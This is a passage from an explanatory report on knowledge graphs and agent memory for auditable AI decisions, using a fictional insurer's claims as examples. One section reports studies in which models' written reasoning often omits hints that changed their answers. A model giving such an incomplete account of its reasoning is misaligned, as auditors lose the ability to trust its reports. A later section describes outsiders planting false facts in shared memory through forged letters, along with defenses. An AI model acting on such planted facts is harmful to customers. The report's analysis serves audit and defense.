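Ordinary accuracy tests don't measure whether an answer can be traced to its evidence. *OntoKG-EQ* (2026) describes work by Ahmad and Khan in which removing the graph search did not lower the answers' word-matching scores but did eliminate the traceable evidence.

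The graph has a clear advantage when the query result is the answer. If someone asks who sold P-17, software can copy "Agent 2" straight from the database, so no model can change it. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a measure that gives full credit when the graph search produces the final answer and partial credit when the model has to choose among the search's results. An answer from the model's memory does not count as grounded in the graph. An answer to "Should we pay C-9?" can earn at most partial credit, since the model has to combine a fact with a rule. The insurer could log each answer's category under this measure so that auditors know which answers to check most closely.

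### Whether the stated reasoning is real

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that text may not be a reliable record of why they chose the answer. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question and, in the cases where the hint changes the model's answer, counting how often the written reasoning mentions it. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

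*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. In those cases, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training predicted this rate better than model size did. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to their tendency to agree with people 53.9% of the time, less often than most other kinds of hint.

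In a keyword-based count, the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. An insurer that stores only the explanation shown to staff may therefore lose the most informative part. These percentages depend on the counting method, though. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

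At the insurer, the hint might be a line in the request such as "I assume this one is fine to pay". That line could sway the agent, which might then write an explanation that mentions only the repair. The record should therefore contain the whole prompt, including remarks that seem irrelevant. None of these results comes from the strongest models of late 2026, whose rates may differ. Baker and colleagues have argued that incomplete written reasoning can still be useful because it may reveal that an agent planned something unsafe. An auditor can treat it as a lead, but not as proof of why the agent acted.

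### Whether logged passages would do as well

An insurer without a graph could log the passages that its agent retrieves. Sulpovar and colleagues argue that passage retrieval keeps no record of versions or deliveries by default, though they accept that companies can add one. In their comparison, knowledge graphs provide only partial provenance and no version identity, traceability or protection against tampering. With either method, the audit record depends on logging that the company adds.

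| What the auditor wants | Logged passages | Logged graph query |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The text behind the answer | Always present | Present only if the log includes source passages |
| The same result from a second search | Not assured with embeddings; assured with BM25 on an unchanged index | Assured for an exact query on the same graph version |
| Evidence that nothing was left out | Weak, since the search returns only the top few | Stronger, if extraction missed nothing |
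| A rule that software can recheck | Difficult with prose | Straightforward with named relations |

For C-9, the passages would have been the better record because they would have shown both the model and the auditor the words "has not repaired it". A log that recorded the triple but not the passage behind it would have contained the same error. For a count of March claims, the graph query is better because the auditor can see every claim it included.

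The difference in repeatability matters less if the insurer saves the retrieved text. Five passages of 300 tokens each take up about 6 kilobytes, so a year of 50,000 questions would need about 300 megabytes. Graph searches that choose their starting points by embedding, as HippoRAG 2 does, can also vary between runs, so their results need saving too.

### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires that "high-risk" systems can automatically record events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk and support monitoring once it is in use. Companies that supply or use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The Act doesn't prescribe a graph, and for most systems it doesn't list what each entry must contain, so a log could probably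 comply without the source passage that exposes the mistake in C-9.

These duties have not yet taken effect. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reported the Council's final approval in June. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), the amendment delayed the duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The remaining high-risk duties, for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, follow in August 2028. A separate duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system has applied since 2 August 2026.

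Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not claims on houses. The logging duty would therefore probably not apply to the agent that paid C-9, even after December 2027, but it would apply to an agent that priced Ana Ruiz's life insurance. The insurer has to set its own retention period for the claims agent's logs, and six months would be too short if an auditor arrived a week late.

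## Keeping the graph current and protected

An auditor can use the insurer's log to see what the graph held when the company paid claim C-9. But the next payment depends on whether the graph is correct today. The graph can become outdated when customers move, policies change hands, or people correct or withdraw the documents behind its facts.

### The routine work

A virtual graph reads the company's tables directly, so it is as current as they are. A stored graph needs software that detects changes. One simple method is to keep a fingerprint of each source document and compare it with a new one every night. The software should also compare the list of documents with the previous night's, because a deleted file has no new fingerprint.

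When a document changes, the software extracts its triples again and compares them with the old ones. Triples in both lists stay, and triples only in the new list go through the usual checks. A triple appears only in the old list either because the author removed the fact or because the model overlooked it this time. If the triple's source sentence is still in the document, the model probably overlooked the fact, and the triple should stay.

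Switching to another extraction model produces many such differences at once. GPT-6 and Gemini 3.1 extracted very different numbers of facts from the same company filings, so the insurer should compare the old and new models on a sample before using the new one to rewrite the graph.

Changes to the ontology can break queries without any error message. Suppose the insurer decides to pay only for permanent repairs and replaces REPAIRED with two relations, one for permanent repairs and one for temporary ones. An old query for REPAIRED then finds nothing, and an agent may report that nobody has repaired the house. A safer order of work is:

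1. Add the new relations as special kinds of REPAIRED, so that the old query still finds both. In a property graph, the software can write the old edge alongside the new one for a while.
2. Reclassify the existing edges by going back to their source passages, and leave an edge as plain REPAIRED if the passage doesn't settle the matter.
3. Move the queries, rules and prompts to the new relations.
4. Rerun the competency questions and compare the answers with the expected ones.
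5. Retire the old relation once the query log shows that no agent uses it.

### Two dates for one fact

Policy P-17 passes from Ana Ruiz to a new holder, Mara Lind, on 1 July 2026, but a clerk doesn't record this until 10 July. A single date can't represent both events. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026), a survey, distinguishes the valid time, when something happened, from the transaction time, when the system recorded it. With a start and an end for each, the insurer's graph contains these edges after 10 July:

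| Edge | True from | True until | Recorded from | Recorded until |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana Ruiz HOLDS P-17 | 3 May 2024 | open | 3 May 2024 | 10 July 2026 |
| Ana Ruiz HOLDS P-17 | 3 May 2024 | 1 July 2026 | 10 July 2026 | open |
| Mara Lind HOLDS P-17 | 1 July 2026 | open | 10 July 2026 | open |

When the clerk makes the entry, the software closes the old version of Ana Ruiz's edge and adds the other two rows, without deleting anything. Each period includes its start date but not its end date, so exactly one person holds the policy on 1 July. Niksarli and Baheti's graph store uses such periods for both dates, according to *Time and Space* (2026).

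A query then needs two dates, the day it is about and the day whose records it should use. If the software stores an open end as a date far in the future, the query looks like this in Cypher:

```
MATCH (person)-[h:HOLDS]->(:Policy {id: 'P-17'})
WHERE h.true_from     <= date('2026-07-05') < h.true_until
  AND h.recorded_from <= date('2026-07-12') < h.recorded_until
RETURN person
```

Here are the answers to the question of who held P-17 on 5 July:

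| Asked on | Records used | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 July | 6 July | Ana Ruiz |
| 12 July | 12 July | Mara Lind |
| 12 July | 6 July | Ana Ruiz |

The answer on 6 July was wrong because nobody had recorded the transfer yet, and no method of storing dates could have prevented that. An auditor needs the last row. If an agent wrote to Ana Ruiz about the policy on 6 July, that row shows that the agent used the records it had. If the graph stored only the true dates, it would return Mara Lind, and the letter would look like the agent's mistake. With only the recording dates, it would still return Ana Ruiz for 5 July after the correction.

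The insurer can also search its decision log for anything an agent did about P-17 between 1 and 10 July, and have someone review it. The graph lagged nine days behind events in this case. Tracking the typical lag for each relation would show which departments report changes late.

An agent still has to query the graph for the right date. Claim C-9 is for a pipe that burst on 2 March, so a query about the claim must use that date. An agent that looks up the current holder in August may send Ana Ruiz's money to Mara Lind.

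### Memory built from conversations

Some companies use a graph as an agent's own long-term memory, filled from its conversations. Zep, a company that sells agent memory, builds its product on an open-source graph engine called Graphiti. Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025), in *Zep*, describe how it processes a message:

1. It stores the message unchanged, with the time someone sent it.
2. A language model reads the message and the four before it, and extracts the people and things mentioned.
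3. Software looks for existing nodes with similar names or descriptions, and the model decides whether any of them is the same thing.
4. The model extracts the relations and their dates, working out phrases such as "two weeks ago" from the time of the message.
5. The model compares each new fact with related older ones. If two contradict each other for the same period, software ends the old fact on the day the new one begins.

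Graphiti links every fact to its original message and gives each edge four dates like those in the insurer's table. But the model is instructed to use the message's date as the start date of a fact stated in the present tense. If Mara Lind writes on 10 July, "I have policy P-17 now", the graph will date the transfer to 10 July and still list Ana Ruiz as the holder for 5 July, even if the transfer had happened by then. Graphiti also always gives priority to newer information, so a mistaken message can cause it to mark a correct fact as ended.

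Mem0, a competitor, started out with a different design. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model extracted facts from each exchange and compared each fact with the ten most similar memories. The model then added the fact, updated an old memory, deleted one, or did nothing. A second version stored the memories as a graph and marked outdated relations as invalid instead of deleting them.

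In April 2026 the company stopped updating and deleting facts. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) explains that overwriting sometimes erased important details. The system now keeps old facts alongside new ones, and its search is supposed to rank the current one first. That is weaker than closing the old fact, because a search for P-17's holder could return both women. In Mem0's own tests on BEAM, a benchmark of very long histories, the new design scored 35.7% on resolving contradictions with a million tokens of history and 16.3% on reasoning about time with ten million. The company also removed graph storage from its open-source software and now offers it only on its paid platform.

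### Memory graphs against simpler methods

In the vendors' early tests, their own products did better than plain retrieval. Rasmussen and colleagues used LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about chat histories of about 115,000 tokens each. GPT-4o answered 71.2% of the questions correctly from 1,600 tokens supplied by Zep, and 60.2% from the whole history. But on questions about what the assistant itself had said, it scored 94.6% with the whole history and 80.4% with Zep.

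Chhikara and colleagues used LoCoMo, a benchmark with shorter conversations of about 26,000 tokens. Giving the model the whole history scored 72.9%, compared with 68.4% for Mem0 with a graph, 66.9% for Mem0 without one, 66.0% for Zep and 61.0% for the best passage retrieval. The graph helped with questions about time but lowered the score on multi-hop questions from 51.2% to 47.2%, even though graphs are supposed to be good at linking facts. Passage retrieval was at a disadvantage because it could supply at most two passages.

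Independent tests in 2026 gave plain retrieval a fairer chance, and it usually won. He, Zhoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Tax*, compared eleven memory systems with a simple search over the raw history, using three benchmarks and three models. They tuned each system to read roughly as much as the simple search. These are the scores with GPT-5.6 Luna, the strongest of the models, for the three graph systems and the simpler methods:

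| Method | LongMemEval | PersonaMem | MINT-Eval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole history | 84.0% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Passage retrieval, one search | 82.0% | 45.1% | 29.9% |
| Passage retrieval, two searches | 90.0% | 48.4% | 34.5% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 81.0% | 45.3% | 27.8% |
| MAGMA | 76.0% | 40.6% | 29.5% |
| PlugMem | 70.0% | 39.8% | 37.8% |

Across all models and benchmarks, graph systems beat two passage searches in 2 of 27 comparisons, both times with PlugMem on MINT-Eval, whose questions require combining or untangling many statements. With GPT-5.6 Luna, HippoRAG 2 stayed within about two points of a single search on all three benchmarks, but with the smaller Qwen3.6-27B it fell five points behind on MINT-Eval.

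He and colleagues traced some of the losses to the stage when facts are written to memory. Of the facts they sampled from the conversations, 79.6% were stored intact in PlugMem and 4.4% were missing entirely. Others were stored but harder to find, because the software had split them up, reworded them or mixed them with unrelated material. Many systems were also more sensitive than plain retrieval to a change of answering model, which matters for a memory that has to stay in use as models are replaced.

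In *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (2026), the best search over raw history answered 88.9% of 72 questions about changed facts correctly, compared with 79.2% for the best of six memory systems, even though a graph that closes old edges should suit such questions. The two were level on 127 questions about time. In *Selective Forgetting* (2026), the memory graph scored 45.4% overall, compared with 53.6% for plain retrieval, and did better only on reasoning about time. Raw messages have an advantage on changed facts because each can carry its date. The retrieval method in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) keeps the timestamps in the text and lets the answering model work out which statement is current.

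Graphs built from conversations do better when they keep the messages whole. *Entity-Memory Graph Retrieval Improves Evidence Coverage in Long-Conversation Question Answering* (2026) links complete messages to the people and things they mention and to the messages before and after them. Its search found more of the needed evidence than a comparable passage search without those links.

All of these methods do poorly when the history contains misleading information. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 234 long conversations in which facts, rules and totals change, and checked whether answers used the current state. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, giving the model the whole history scored 14.9%, embedding search 20.5%, HippoRAG 18.4%, Mem0 17.7%, Microsoft GraphRAG 17.4% and LightRAG 9.3%. Their own system, StateMem, scored 36.3%.

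StateMem marks a replaced fact as superseded, keeps it for audits and hides it from the answering model. This step alone raised the score from 17.4% to 29.8%. It also flags facts that depend on the changed one. At the insurer, if P-17 got a new holder, the system would flag the policy's contact address and bank details for checking. Flagging didn't raise the overall score, because the system sometimes treated facts that were still right as doubtful. Fan, Liu and colleagues designed the system and the traps together, so its lead is probably an upper bound. They also didn't test Zep, whose dated edges do a similar job.

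Dates also don't help if the search misses the fact. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) tested a two-date graph on 60 LongMemEval questions, and the right memory was among the top ten results for 46.7% of them.

Answering questions from a memory graph costs less than rereading the whole history. In *EngramaBench* (2026), answering 150 questions cost $3.33 with the whole history, $0.67 with a graph and $0.36 with Mem0, not counting the cost of building either memory.

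### The dispute over scores

The vendors dispute each other's results. According to Atlan, Zep originally claimed 84% on LoCoMo, and Mem0 recalculated the score as 58.44%. Zep's reply, *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics*, corrected the figure to 75.14% and objected that Mem0's test had treated both speakers as the same user and put timestamps in the message text instead of the proper field. Chhikara and colleagues report that Zep often failed to answer questions about newly added memories but did better hours later. If that holds in general, a graph can remain out of date for some time after new information is added.

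Later comparisons have problems too. Mem0's comparison page puts Mem0's 2026 score on LongMemEval, 93.4%, next to Zep's score from January 2025, 71.2%. It also lists 63.8% as the score for giving the model the whole conversation history, but in Rasmussen and colleagues' results that is Zep's score with a smaller model. Zep has since reported 90.2% on LongMemEval and 94.7% on LoCoMo.

The benchmarks are weak. Penfield Labs (2026), in *We audited LoCoMo*, found errors in 99 of LoCoMo's 1,540 reference answers, so a perfect system should score about 93.6%. Zep's score of 94.7% is higher, which suggests that the judge was lenient, unless Zep corrected the answers first. A lenient judge is likely, because the usual one, GPT-4o mini, accepted 62.8% of answers that Penfield Labs had deliberately made vague and wrong. Penfield Labs also points out that a LongMemEval history fits into a current model's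 context, so the benchmark partly measures how well a model reads long text.

### One store for many agents

A mistake in one department's own files usually stays there, but in a shared graph the false triple "Leo Park REPAIRED H-4" reaches the agent that pays claims, the one that prices renewals and the one that recommends plumbers. If the agents also write their conclusions back, "H-4 is in good condition" looks like independent evidence for the false triple. The insurer can prevent this by marking facts that agents inferred and never counting them as a second source.

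Memory stores also accumulate unusable entries. *Agentic Context Management* (Dadhich, 2026) cites an audit of one memory library in which only 38 of 10,134 entries, gathered over 32 days, were usable. Dadhich works for Maximem, which sells a competing system.

Combining data also creates a privacy risk. Dadhich lists cases in which one user's preferences appeared in another user's session. The proposed defense is to separate customers' data both in storage and in each query, and to take the user's identity from the login credential instead of trusting what the application sends. Separating the data in both places is worthwhile because filters can fail. Mem0's release notes, for example, list a fix to the filters that keep its customers' data apart in one type of database.

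An outsider may also try to plant a false fact, for example in a letter or a chat. A system that always prefers newer information is especially exposed, because one false message can both add a fact and close the true one. Several defenses limit the damage:

- **Decide which source may change which relation.** Only the underwriting system should be able to change HOLDS. A letter about a transfer can create a task for a clerk but not an edge.
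- **Hold new facts from outside in a separate area** until a person or a second source confirms them, at least where money or access depends on them.
- **Give each agent write access only to the relations it needs.** The marketing agent has no reason to write anything about claims.
- **Keep dated copies of the graph,** so that the company can go back to a version from before the problem.

### Removing everything from one source

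Suppose the insurer discovers that letter 131, apparently from Ana Ruiz, is a forgery, and that the graph accepted its claim that P-17 now belongs to a Max Stone. Deleting the letter isn't enough. The cleanup has five steps:

1. Remove the letter from the search index and block it from extraction, so that the nightly update doesn't bring the facts back.
2. Withdraw every fact whose only source is the letter. A fact that another document supports stays, without the reference to the letter.
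3. Reopen the facts that the letter closed. The false transfer put an end date on Ana Ruiz's HOLDS edge, and without this step P-17 would have no holder at all.
4. Redo whatever the software built from those facts, including inferred facts, merged nodes, summaries and agents' own memories.
5. Search the decision log for answers and payments that used the withdrawn facts, and have a person review them.

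The insurer withdraws a forged fact by ending its recorded period, so agents stop using it but an auditor can still see it. If a customer has a legal right to have their data erased, the insurer instead has to delete it from the graph, the passages and any copies, and keep only as much in the log as the law allows.

*Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) reports that Graphiti can delete a stored message by its identifier but has no command to delete everything that matches a query. The insurer would therefore have to save the identifier of every message it created from letter 131. Deleted text can also return through summaries. Zep's release notes describe a fault, since fixed, in which the next update could copy prohibited text back into a user's summary. Deleting a harmless test letter first would show whether any trace survives.

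### What companies have measured

Few results from working deployments have been published, and those come from the companies themselves. In SiliconANGLE's *Scalable intelligence layer powers Microsoft AI agents* (2026), an interview from a series about a Neo4j event, Microsoft vice president Jeevan Pathuri describes a graph of the parts that go into the company's products. He says the graph let the supply-chain team put 10 to 15 agents into production within a few weeks, because the team didn't have to rediscover the same relations for each one. He gives no figures for the agents' accuracy, the cost of the graph or how long the same agents would have taken to deploy without it.

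LinkedIn's own tests of the graph behind its database agent are more useful because they include a baseline, though that baseline is only bare table definitions. Even with the full graph, about half of the answers were wrong. Neither company has published how much work its graph takes to maintain or how often its agents acted on outdated facts.
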